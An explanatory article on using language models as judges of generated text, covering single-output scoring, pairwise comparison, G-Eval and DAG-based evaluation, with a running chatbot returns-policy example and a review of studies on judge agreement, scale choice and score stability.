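# Judging generated text with a language model: single-output scoring, pairwise comparison, G-Eval and DAG-based evaluation

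## What is an LLM judge, and how do the four methods relate?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates text, usually text written by another language model. A developer gives it the text and a standard to apply, and it returns a score, a yes-or-no verdict or a choice between candidates. Developers use judges to compare models, to test a chatbot before release and to monitor its answers afterwards. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and the name is still in use.

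In single-output scoring, the judge sees one text and grades it. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. G-Eval, introduced in 2023, is a procedure for turning a written criterion into a score. DAG-based evaluation splits the judgement into small questions and arranges them in a directed acyclic graph (DAG), roughly a flow chart without loops.

### Why generated text is hard to grade

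Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot, "What if these shoes don't fit?", and the shop gives a full refund for unworn shoes returned within 30 days. Reply A is "We offer a 30-day full refund at no extra cost." The question and this reply come from *LLM-as-a-Judge in 2026*, Ip's guide to DeepEval, an open-source library for running judges. Reply B, from a rival system, is "Sorry to hear that! Send them back within 60 days, worn or not, and we'll refund you or swap the size." Reply A is correct but leaves out the condition that the shoes be unworn. Reply B is more pleasant to read and promises terms the shop does not offer.

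Many other replies would be as good as A, so the older automatic measures work poorly here, because they count the words an output shares with a reference answer, which is a known good answer. BLEU, which began in machine translation, calculates the share of the output's one-word, two-word, three-word and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. It combines the four shares by a geometric mean and lowers the score if the output is short. ROUGE is a family of measures from automatic summarisation. One member, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps.

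Word overlap can give a false reply a high score and a sensible reply a low one. If Reply A is the reference, a copy of it with "60" in place of "30" is false but still matches in nine words out of ten. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of the opposite error. One friend suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply declines and asks for something active, while the system's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but they share no words, so the system's reply gets a BLEU score of 0.

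Liu and his co-authors then checked how well such measures track human ratings. They used rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings match on a scale from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. On Twitter conversations, four-word BLEU reached 0.34 and ROUGE 0.12. On technical support chats, the figures were 0.12 and 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Ratings from two random halves of the human panel correlated at about 0.95, so disagreement among the raters does not explain the low figures.

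Seven years later, *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared LLM judges with overlap measures. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, the average correlation with those ratings was 0.19 for ROUGE-1, which counts single words, and 0.51 for the GPT-4 judge. On dialogue, the correlations were 0.26 for BLEU and 0.59 for the judge. The judge's correlations were much higher, though still only moderate.

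Overlap metrics are useful in some domains. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports correlations of 0.70 for BLEU and 0.68 for ROUGE with the grades that human reviewers gave 45 case solutions. The correlations are probably this high because a legal case solution has an expected line of reasoning and an expected vocabulary, which customer-service replies lack.

People can grade text by its meaning, but this is slow. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had business experts grade six models' answers to 413 open-ended executive questions. One question, with its six long answers, took about five hours, and the whole exercise took more than 4,000 hours. An LLM judge is appealing because it can also grade text by its meaning, and doing so takes only a model call.

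### What a judge takes in and gives back

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) expresses judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J receives n candidate outputs and returns a result R. With one candidate the judgement is pointwise, with two it is pairwise, and with more it is listwise. The result may be a score for each candidate, a ranking, or a selection of the best.

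The formula leaves out the rest of the prompt. A judge needs the task (here, the customer's question), the output, and a criterion, which is the one quality to assess, such as helpfulness or compliance with a policy. It may also get a reference answer or source documents. For the shoe replies, it needs the returns policy, because without it no judge, however capable, can know that 60 days is wrong. The judge can also write a rationale, a short explanation of its score or choice.

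Zheng and colleagues named three types of judge:

- In *pairwise comparison* the judge gets a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie.
- In *single answer grading* it assigns a score to one answer. This is single-output scoring under another name, and "pointwise", "absolute" and "direct" scoring all mean the same thing.
- In *reference-guided grading* the prompt also contains a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues used it for mathematics, because GPT-4 as a judge sometimes accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve when asked separately.

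They add that developers can combine the types. Reference-guided grading has to be combined with one of the others, because a reference is added to a single-output or pairwise prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Simply Explained*, a guide from Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, Vongthongsri accordingly counts two basic types, single-output and pairwise, and treats the reference as optional.

Whether to judge one output or compare two depends on what the developer wants to know. As the practitioner's review *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* points out, some criteria do not suit comparison. For example, a reply either keeps to the source document or it doesn't, but a comparison shows only which of two replies does so better. Reply B might well beat a third reply that promised 90 days and still be wrong.

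### Where G-Eval and DAG-based evaluation fit

The four methods work at different levels. Single-output scoring and pairwise comparison differ in what the judge sees. G-Eval is a form of single-output scoring, so *From XAI to Stories* (2026) classifies it as a pointwise method. In G-Eval, the model writes evaluation steps from the criterion, and the score is an average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. A DAG organises several judge calls, most of them small single-output judgements, and one of those calls can be a G-Eval. According to DeepEval's documentation page *DAG (Deep Acyclic Graph)*, an answer in the graph either ends the evaluation with a fixed score or leads to another step, and if that step is a G-Eval, its score becomes the final one.

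So a developer can use G-Eval inside a DAG, or single-output scoring without either. (The vocabulary is also looser in software than in the research. DeepEval ships a pairwise judge called ArenaGEval, whereas the G-Eval of the 2023 paper scores one output at a time.)

For the two shoe replies the methods might return something like the following. The numbers are invented.

| Method | What the judge sees | Result |
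|---|---|---|
| Single-output scoring for helpfulness, 1 to 5 | One reply at a time | A: 4; B: 5 |
| G-Eval for helpfulness, 1 to 5 | One reply at a time, with the evaluation steps | A: 3.8; B: 4.6 |
| Pairwise comparison for helpfulness | Both replies together | B is better |
| DAG: a policy check, then G-Eval for helpfulness | One reply at a time, with the returns policy at the check | A: passes, then 3.8; B: fails, 0 |

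The DAG reverses the verdict because the criterion and the evidence changed, not because the graph has better judgement. A plain single-output judge with the returns policy in its prompt, asked whether the reply complies, could reject Reply B just as well. The graph only makes the policy check a gate, which is a check whose failure fixes the final score whatever the output's other qualities. Once the judge has found a violation, Reply B's charm can't raise its score.

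The judge may still miss the violation. According to DeepEval, the individual answers in a graph still come from a language model and can vary. Its documentation includes a refund-policy gate much like this one, but the sample code gives the judge the reply without the policy. If someone copied that code unchanged, the judge would have no policy to check "60 days" against.

### How to test a judge

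No instrument measures the true quality of a reply, so researchers test a judge against human raters. Both score or compare the same outputs, and a statistic summarizes how well their judgments match.

The simplest statistic is agreement, the share of cases in which two judges, human or model, give the same verdict. If a judge and a human rater pick the same reply in eight of ten pairs, agreement is 80%. The same calculation works for a judge that scores one output at a time, since its scores for two replies imply a preference. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) converts scores into preferences this way, which lets single-output and pairwise judges be compared by the same measure.

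An agreement rate means little without knowing how often raters would agree by chance. Two raters choosing at random between two options agree half the time, or a third of the time if a tie is a third option. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time with ties excluded and 66% with ties included. The agreement expected by chance is 50% for the first figure and 33% for the second.

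Cohen's kappa, written κ, builds the floor into the number:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. With two equally common options, 80% agreement gives (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. With three, it gives 0.7.

The floors of 50% and 33% assume that raters use the options evenly, but often they do not. Suppose 95 of 100 shop replies comply with the policy, and a judge passes all 100. It agrees with the human raters 95% of the time but catches none of the five violations. Chance agreement is also 95%, so κ is 0. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models labelled the same answers, and they often agreed on one label simply because nearly every answer got a "false". κ averaged 0.118 across all labels and pairs of models. The review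 *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a milder case, in which 80% raw agreement in one dataset corresponded to a κ of 0.59.

Agreement is a suitable measure for verdicts, but for scores researchers more often report rank correlation, which measures how closely the judge's ordering of the outputs matches the raters'. Suppose the human raters give four replies 5, 4, 3 and 1 out of 5, and the judge gives them 9, 6, 7 and 2 out of 10. The judge has swapped the second and third. Four replies make six pairs, of which five are in the same order and one is reversed. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of pairs, so here it is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Spearman's rho is calculated from the difference between each reply's two ranks and is 0.8 on the same data, so a tau from one paper is not directly comparable with a rho from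 another. A judge that scored at random would average 0 on both.

Rank correlation doesn't require the two scales in that example to match, which is convenient but can hide disagreement between the scores. A judge that marks every reply one point below the human score has a perfect rank correlation and an agreement of zero. If the shop uses this judge and blocks every reply that scores under 3, it will block replies that people would have let through. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore tests judges first by correlation and then by κ.

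A judge's agreement with people also has a practical upper limit, because people disagree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge matched human annotators on 86.7% of labels (κ = 0.71), and the annotators matched one another on 88.9% (κ = 0.76), so the judge has almost no room to improve on that test. The limit is lower on harder material. When two of the experts in *EuroExec* ranked the same six answers, their rankings correlated at a tau of only 0.34. A judge that reached 0.34 there would be doing about as well as a second expert, even though the number looks poor on its own.

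A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people rated the text. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, re-examined SummEval, the collection on which G-Eval reached 0.51, where three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The scores of one judge, a mid-sized open model, correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' scores, depending on the criterion, and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. These are Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves instead of the ranks. Each crowdworker's scores predicted the average of the other four at above 0.6, so the crowdworkers were not rating at random. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did, so the low correlation with them was not due to a weak judge.

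It is unclear why the panels diverge. The experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second, so the procedure may explain the difference as much as expertise does, and this is only one dataset. Something similar could happen with the shoes. Shoppers who have never read the returns policy would probably prefer Reply B, while the staff who have to process the refunds would prefer Reply A. A judge that picked B would then rate well if we compared it with the shoppers and badly if we compared it with the staff.

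## How does a judge score one output at a time?

In single-output scoring, the wording of the prompt is most of what a developer can control. For example, the prompt that Zheng and colleagues used with GPT-4 in 2023 opens with an instruction to act as an impartial judge, followed by six criteria: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model must write a short explanation and then give a rating from 1 to 10 in double square brackets, so that a program can find the number. The user's question and the answer come at the end, between markers.

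The prompt has no rubric, so the model has no description of what separates a 6 from an 8. Because one score covers six criteria, a dull but accurate answer and a lively but wrong one can both get a 6. Zheng and colleagues list combining the criteria into one score among the limitations of their work.

### A vague prompt and a better one

Here is a vague prompt for the shoe shop's chatbot:

> Rate the helpfulness of this customer-service reply from 1 to 5.
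>
> Reply: {reply}

And here is a better one for the same criterion:

> You are checking replies that a shop's chatbot sent to customers who asked about returns.
>
> Criterion: helpfulness. A reply is helpful if the customer could act on it without asking again. Ignore tone and length. Do not check whether the reply is true.
>
> 5: says what the customer can do, by when, and on what conditions
>
> 4: says what the customer can do, but leaves out either the deadline or the conditions
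>
> 3: says what the customer can do and nothing more
>
> 2: is about returns but gives the customer nothing to act on
>
> 1: does not address the question
>
> Question: {question}
>
> Reply: {reply}
>
> Explain in one or two sentences what is present and what is missing. Then give the score. Answer in JSON with the fields "explanation" and "score".

Under the second prompt, Reply A ("We offer a 30-day full refund at no extra cost") should get a 4, because it gives an option and a deadline but no conditions. Reply B should get a 5, even though its 60-day claim is false. Compliance with the policy is a separate criterion and needs its own prompt, with the returns policy among the inputs. A judge with the vague prompt might return the same two scores, or it might take "helpful" to mean friendly. Either way, the developer would have no rule to check the scores against.

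The shop could save a call by asking for both scores in one prompt. The risk is halo, where a rater's overall impression influences every separate score. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had language models grade school essays on five competencies and measured how much the five scores correlated beyond what essay quality explained. When six cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate call instead of scoring all five in one, that leftover correlation fell from a median of 0.31 to 0.16.

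A more detailed prompt does not always make a judge more accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten recent models with prompts of three lengths, ranging from one sentence to a long text with principles, steps and worked examples. Prompt length made practically no difference to agreement with human raters when the models rated the sentiment of a sentence. The longest prompt slightly improved agreement on toxicity, a quality people disagree about more.

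On a third task, marking answers right or wrong, accuracy barely changed between prompts, but the kind of error did. The judges were right about 96.5% of the time, which leaves about 21 errors in 600 answers. With the shortest prompt, 81% of those errors (about 17) were wrong answers marked right. With the longest, 52% (about 11) were. The longest prompt is therefore better for a shop that mainly wants to stop false promises.

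The output format can fail too. In a pilot for Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to end its explanation with a verdict, and for about 24% of calls the program found none, because the explanation had run into the length limit. Ayyagari blames repetitive loops that an unusually small reasoning budget brought on, so the rate is not typical. A schema, which forces the model to fill in named fields, cut the failures to almost nothing and still let the explanation come first. (The pilot compared pairs of answers, but a single score can get cut off in the same way.)

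### Yes or no, 1 to 5, or 0 to 100?

A yes/no verdict suits a criterion that is either met or not, such as whether a reply follows the returns policy. A five-point scale suits a quality that varies by degree, and is short enough for a developer to write a rule for each point. Writing a rule for each of the 101 points on a scale from 0 to 100 is impractical, so the judge has to interpret most of the scores without one.

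*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three numeric scales. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six test sets, once on each scale. The table shows the agreement between the average human score and the average model score as an intraclass correlation. This measure is 1 when the scores are identical and, unlike a rank correlation, drops if the models always score a point higher than the humans.

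| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chat answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

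The 0–5 scale ranks first overall and 0–10 last, except on MT-Bench, where 0–10 ranks first. I would not rely heavily on this order, since each row has only 25 items. The human raters also changed scales along with the models, which may explain part of the dip at 0–10. Agreement among the six male raters fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10. The results differ far more between tasks, such as judging toxicity and judging summary quality, than between scales that end at 5 or 100.

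Vaugrante and Hagendorff got a different order. They converted all scores to a 1–7 scale, and on average a judge missed the human rating by 0.51 points when it had scored from 1 to 7, and by 0.43 when it had scored from 0 to 100. Rounding may well explain the gap. The human rating was an average over ten or fifteen people, so it could be 4.5, and a judge that answers in whole numbers from 1 to 7 cannot hit 4.5 however good it is. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, which removes that handicap, and in their data the finer scale had no advantage. (G-Eval gets fractions out of a coarse scale by another route, averaging over the probabilities of the ratings.)

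One scale, −3 to 3, clearly performed badly. With it, the judges in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they treated 0 as "neutral" rather than "halfway to very toxic". Changing only the scale could move a judge's average score by as much as 0.93 points on the 1–7 range.

None of these experiments included yes/no verdicts on the same criterion, and the closest evidence is limited. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications, nine model judgements of each criterion agreed pairwise 94.1% of the time on whether the text satisfied it. When the verdict also had to separate "contradicted" from "unsatisfied", agreement was 92.3%. The distinction is useful and the drop is small, and some of the difference may simply reflect that merging two labels can't lower agreement.

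Converting a judge's scores to yes/no afterwards is riskier than asking a yes/no question from the start. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) took verdicts of 0, 0.5 and 1 and converted every 0.5 to a yes or a no. The ranking of the judges by accuracy then had almost no relation to the original ranking (a correlation of 0.03). The conversion rule counted each 0.5 as correct, so the judges that gave 0.5 most often gained the most.

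### What an absolute score allows

If the judge gives a reply a 4, the shop can use that score without comparing the reply to another one. It can set a pass threshold of 3 and send anything lower to a member of staff. It can also average the scores of each day's conversations and investigate when the average drops, for example from 4.3 to 3.8.

A developer can also use single-output scores in a regression test, which checks that a new version of the chatbot can still do what the old version could. The developer has both versions answer a fixed set of customer questions and looks for questions on which the score fell. A pairwise judge could also find regressions, but its verdicts would not show whether either version is good enough to release.

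All of these uses take for granted that a 4 means the same thing next month as it does today.

### The scale has no fixed meaning

Sunkavalli tested that assumption by treating models the way exam boards treat human examiners. Twelve model judges graded 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1000. Their scores all correlated about equally well with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but these correlations don't show how lenient or strict each judge was. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points on the same essays.

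Human examiners also differ in strictness, though much less if trained. Two trained raters' average scores on a set of English essays were about 1% of the scale apart, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it.

A judge's strictness can change which outputs pass. When Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian essays, 56% of all the essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the stricter judges. One remedy is to have people score a sample of essays, then subtract the judge's average offset from its scores. Doing this with 100 essays cut wrong fails to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified. Some of the remaining error may come from the human scores, which were provided by online correction services with no second marker. The correction removes the average offset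 but not the disagreement about individual essays. Most of the benefit came from the first ten human-scored essays, which reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167, while a hundred reduced it only to 160.

Upgrading a judge to a new version of the same model can shift scores as much as switching to a different model. When Sunkavalli went from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the same essays scored 133 points lower on average. A school that made this upgrade between terms could have mistaken the drop for a decline in its pupils' writing. Moving from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised scores by 125 points. Pinning the version (always calling one fixed release) prevents these shifts only while the provider keeps that release available, and one of the twelve judges became unavailable during the study.

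So a developer who monitors scores over time has to monitor the judge as well. Sunkavalli keeps a fixed set of outputs, scores them again with each new version of the judge, and tests whether the paired differences average zero. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points, needed about a hundred essays. A simpler precaution for a regression test is to score the old chatbot's stored answers again alongside the new ones, so that the same judge scores both.

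The same pattern appears with chat answers. Ayyagari had four judges rate the same answers from 1 to 10, and the judges' averages ranged from 7.64 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 9.58 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). A score of 8.5 is therefore above average for Claude but more than a point below average for Gemini, whose scores are so close to 10 that they leave hardly any room to separate good answers from excellent ones. Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that absolute scores would probably shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

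Rewording the prompt can have a similar effect. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese rubric, the ranking of judges from lenient to strict barely changed (Kendall's tau of 0.89). Paraphrasing the English rubric changed the ranking more (tau of 0.56), so a judge could be among the more lenient under one wording and among the stricter under another.

### The same judge can give a different score next time

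Even with the judge and the prompt fixed, a second call may return a different score. Part of the reason is temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. At zero the output should in principle be the same every time. In practice it isn't, at least on the cloud platform that Ayyagari used, possibly because the service processes requests in batches and tiny rounding differences build up. (Ayyagari did not test the cause.)

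How often the score changes depends a great deal on the task:

- *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times at a temperature of 0.7. Between 86% and 90% got the same score in all five runs.
- In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judge repeated 82 rubric verdicts and agreed with itself on 71.
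- *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) had a judge score 312 attempts at transcribing tables three times. The three scores were identical for 68.6% of them, and in the worst case 25 points apart.
- On MT-Bench, the open-ended chat questions, *Qwen 3* gave the same judgement in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases, according to *Rating Roulette* (2025).

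The order is roughly what one would expect, since checking a list of facts leaves less to opinion than rating a chat answer. How steady a judge is also depends on the criterion. On news summaries, two of the judges in *Rating Roulette* were steady on coherence and factual consistency but very unsteady on fluency.

Averages are much steadier than single scores. In *ListQA*, more than a tenth of the individual scores changed, but no model's average moved by more than 0.0017 because the increases and decreases cancelled out. This steadiness helps when comparing two versions of a chatbot over thousands of replies, unless the versions are very close. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, repeated its judge's calls ten times and found that the uncertainty in an average was about as large as the usual gap between neighbouring models.

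This is less reassuring when a threshold is applied to one reply at a time, or when the judge's scores are used to pick the best of several attempts. The table-transcription judge scored eight attempts per table in three rounds, and the same attempt or attempts came top in every round for only 16 of 39 tables. Ayyagari used judges at temperature zero to score two models on each question, and checked whether the result, a win for either model or a tie, changed from one run to the next. It changed in 0.74% of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge and in 14.71% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

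A developer can call the judge several times and average the scores, perhaps only for replies near the threshold. This makes the score steadier but not more accurate. If a judge is 150 points too strict, as some of Sunkavalli's nearly were, the mean of ten calls will still be 150 points too low.

### Scoring against a reference answer

One way to base a score on something outside the judge is to put a reference answer in the prompt. The best-known evidence for this comes from Zheng and colleagues and is now mainly of historical interest. In one of their examples, a man buys books for $100, $90 and $90. When GPT-4 was asked to solve the problem itself, it gave the correct total, $280. When it was asked to judge two answers, $115 and $295, it marked the second as correct and, in its explanation, added 100, 90 and 90 to get 295.

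They then tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, showing it two models' answers in both orders, for a total of 20 trials. The trials were comparisons, but a single-output judge can also make the error they counted, which was accepting a wrong answer as correct. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 made this error in 14 trials. When the prompt told it to solve the problem first, it still made the error in 6, because it often copied the mistake in front of it into its own working. The count fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate call, without seeing the answers, and was then given its own solution as a reference. The reference helped because the wrong answers couldn't influence GPT-4's solution, not because it added knowledge the model lacked.

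This evidence is limited to ten questions and one old model. Newer judges do very well when they only have to check a final answer against a verified one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's ten judges averaged 96.5% on this task, with questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. That figure somewhat overstates the judges' performance, because for 553 of the 600 answers, the "correct" verdict was whatever at least 90% of the judge set-ups had agreed on. People settled only the other 47. On those 47, two set-ups that differed only in the model disagreed more than a third of the time.

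Grading the reasoning behind an answer is harder, even with a reference. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 solutions that high-school students wrote in real exams. Four judges (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.5 Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) each received the problem, the student's solution, and a reference solution with a step-by-step scoring rubric. They had to reason through the steps before scoring.

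The best judge, Qwen, matched the expert's score on 38% of the solutions and was off by two points or more on 26%. DeepSeek was off by that much on 49%. In these rubrics, two points usually stand for a whole step of the argument. The rubrics were clear enough for people, since a second human who marked 50 of the solutions gave the same score on 82% and never differed by two points.

The same judges did better on solutions that language models had written to the same problems. Gemini's share of large errors was 29% on the students' work and 13% on the models'. A judge that does well in tests on model-written samples may therefore do worse on text by people. This is less of a concern for the shop, whose judge grades a chatbot. Mao and colleagues examined Gemini's 64 large errors on student work and found that the most common kind (26 cases) concerned how heavily to penalise a mistake. Gemini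 often gave partial credit for reasoning that was not there. In another 20 cases, it let pass a gap in the logic that the human marker had penalised.

The judge's scores also depend on how well the reference is written. If the shop used Reply A as the reference for the question about shoes, the judge would rightly mark down "60 days", but it would have no reason to penalize a reply for omitting the condition that the shoes be unworn, because Reply A omits it too. For a question with many good answers, it is safer to give the judge the returns policy itself, or to say in the prompt that the reference is one acceptable reply and that other replies should not lose points for using different wording or making a different but permitted offer.

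## How does G-Eval turn a criterion into a score?

Unlike ordinary single-output scoring, G-Eval has the model write its own evaluation steps and uses an average as the final score. Liu and colleagues illustrate both differences by scoring news summaries for coherence.

### From a criterion to a form

The developer writes the first two parts of the prompt, the task introduction and the criterion. In the introduction, the developer tells the model that it will get one summary of a news article and must rate it on one quality. The criterion names that quality, defines it and sets its scale. Coherence, for example, is rated from 1 to 5 and defined as "the collective quality of all sentences". A coherent summary builds from one sentence to the next instead of piling up related facts.

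The developer then adds the line "Evaluation Steps:" and lets the model continue. For coherence, it wrote three steps:

1. Read the article and find its main topic and key points.
2. Compare the summary with the article, and check that it covers those points in a clear and logical order.
3. Give a score from 1 to 5.

The model writes these steps before it sees any summary, and it uses the same steps for every summary. Liu and colleagues call this "auto chain-of-thought", which is a little misleading because chain of thought normally means that a model reasons about a particular case before answering. Here the model reasons about the criterion in general, then must score each summary with only a number.

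The steps the model writes can also depart from the criterion. The second step above partly checks coverage, which the human raters in SummEval scored separately under "relevance". When the criterion is how engaging a chat reply is, the last step is to briefly explain the rating, although the prompt ends with an instruction to give only scores.

The finished prompt contains the introduction, the criterion, the steps, the article and the summary, followed by a form with one blank labeled "Coherence:".

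### Averaging over the possible ratings

The paper's example is a summary of an article about the pundit Paul Merson, who has restarted a row with the footballer Andros Townsend. Townsend had come on as a substitute with seven minutes left, but the summary mistakenly describes Merson as the substitute. G-Eval gives the summary a coherence score of 2.59, though scores on the form are meant to be whole numbers.

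The fraction comes from the way a language model produces text. Before it writes a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. G-Eval takes the probabilities of the ratings, multiplies each rating by its probability and adds up the results:

score = p(s₁) × s₁ + p(s₂) × s₂ + … + p(sₙ) × sₙ

Here s₁ to sₙ are the ratings on the scale, and p(sᵢ) is the probability that the model gives rating sᵢ. Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to two summaries:

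| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Likeliest rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First summary | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.25 |
| Second summary | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 | 3 | 2.70 |

For the first summary, the sum is 0.20 + 1.80 + 1.00 + 0.25 = 3.25. A judge that printed only its most likely rating would give both summaries a 3. The averages differ because the judge assigns more probability to 4 than to 2 for the first summary, and the reverse for the second.

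Liu and colleagues wanted to fix two problems with plain scoring. First, a single digit often dominates, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the scores hardly vary and correlate poorly with human ratings. Second, models mostly print whole numbers even when prompted for decimals, so many outputs tie. Ties are still common with newer judges. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports tie rates of 24.8% for GPT-5.2 and between 55% and 60% for three other models.

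Averaging helps only if the judge spreads its probability over several ratings. If it puts 99.9% on 3 for every summary, the averages will all be close to 3, and the summaries will be ranked by tiny differences that may mean nothing. Averaging also doesn't correct a judge that is too strict, and neither do repeated calls.

GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues had the model rate each summary 20 times at a temperature of 1 and used the share of each rating as an estimate of its probability. If 12 of the 20 ratings are a 3, the estimated probability of a 3 is 0.60.

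Twenty samples give a fairly rough estimate. For the two summaries in the table, the average of 20 ratings would typically miss the true average by about 0.16. Their true averages are 0.55 apart, so averaging 20 ratings of each would put them in the right order about 99% of the time. If the gap were 0.10, the order would be right only about two times in three. A rating with a probability of 5% doesn't appear in more than a third of sets of 20 ratings.

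### How closely the scores matched human ratings

The strongest earlier method on SummEval was UniEval, a smaller model that evaluates text by answering questions about it. Its average Spearman correlation with the human ratings was 0.474, compared with 0.514 for G-Eval with GPT-4. G-Eval's lead came mainly from factual consistency, fluency and relevance, since the two were almost level on coherence (0.582 for G-Eval and 0.575 for UniEval). With GPT-3.5 as the judge, G-Eval's average was only 0.401, so the gap between the two judge models was larger than the gap between UniEval and G-Eval with GPT-4.

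Topical-Chat contains 360 replies in conversations about an interesting fact, rated for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (whether the reply uses the fact). G-Eval's average Spearman correlation was 0.588 with GPT-4 and 0.585 with GPT-3.5, against 0.417 for UniEval. By Pearson correlation, the lead over UniEval almost vanished, at 0.575 to 0.552. (The paper's caption gives the wrong names for these two statistics, as Chiang and Lee (2023) noticed in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*.)

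QAGS tests whether a judge can tell when a summary contradicts its article. G-Eval with GPT-4 had the highest average Spearman correlation at 0.611, compared with 0.575 for UniEval and 0.461 for G-Eval with GPT-3.5. But on summaries that mostly copy sentences from the article, two older methods had higher Pearson correlations than G-Eval.

The QAGS result is also weak evidence for the G-Eval procedure. The prompt printed for this test contains the article, the summary and a question about whether the summary contains a factual inconsistency. It has no evaluation steps or rating scale, so the test mostly measures GPT-4's ability to check facts.

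Liu and colleagues also found that G-Eval gave model-written summaries higher scores than human-written ones, even where people preferred the human ones.

### Which part of the method did the work?

To find out, Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method and ran it on SummEval again, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Version | Average Spearman | Average Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Full G-Eval | 0.514 | 0.418 |
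| Without the evaluation steps | 0.500 | 0.407 |
| Without the probabilities | 0.502 | 0.446 |
| A bare request for a score from 1 to 5 | 0.479 | 0.377 |

Each part of G-Eval slightly improves the judge's correlation with human ratings when measured by Spearman's rho, but removing the probabilities improves it when measured by Kendall's tau. Liu et al. attribute the Kendall's tau result to ties, and a small example shows how ties can cause it.

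Suppose human raters rank six summaries from best to worst with no ties, and a judge that outputs only whole numbers gives the top three a 4 and the bottom three a 3. The judge orders nine of the 15 pairs correctly and ties the other six. The usual software version of tau allows for ties by dividing by √(pairs the judge did not tie × pairs the humans did not tie), so tau is 9 / √(9 × 15) = 0.77.

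Now the judge uses averages, which break all six ties. It gets four of these pairs right and two wrong, which is better than chance. The totals are 13 right and 2 wrong, so tau is (13 − 2) / 15 = 0.73. Tau has fallen even though the judge ranks more pairs correctly, because the ties counted for little and the two mistakes count in full. Spearman's rho rises on the same data, from 0.88 to 0.89. The paper's explanation is therefore plausible, and the higher tau without probabilities is not a reason to prefer whole-number scores.

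The Spearman differences are also weak evidence. They are 0.014 for the steps and 0.012 for the probabilities, reported without error ranges. The paper also gives full G-Eval's average across the four criteria as 0.514, when it is actually 0.536. Recalculating the other averages gives 0.520 without the steps and 0.519 without the probabilities. The full method still scores highest, but the 0.022 error in its average is larger than either difference.

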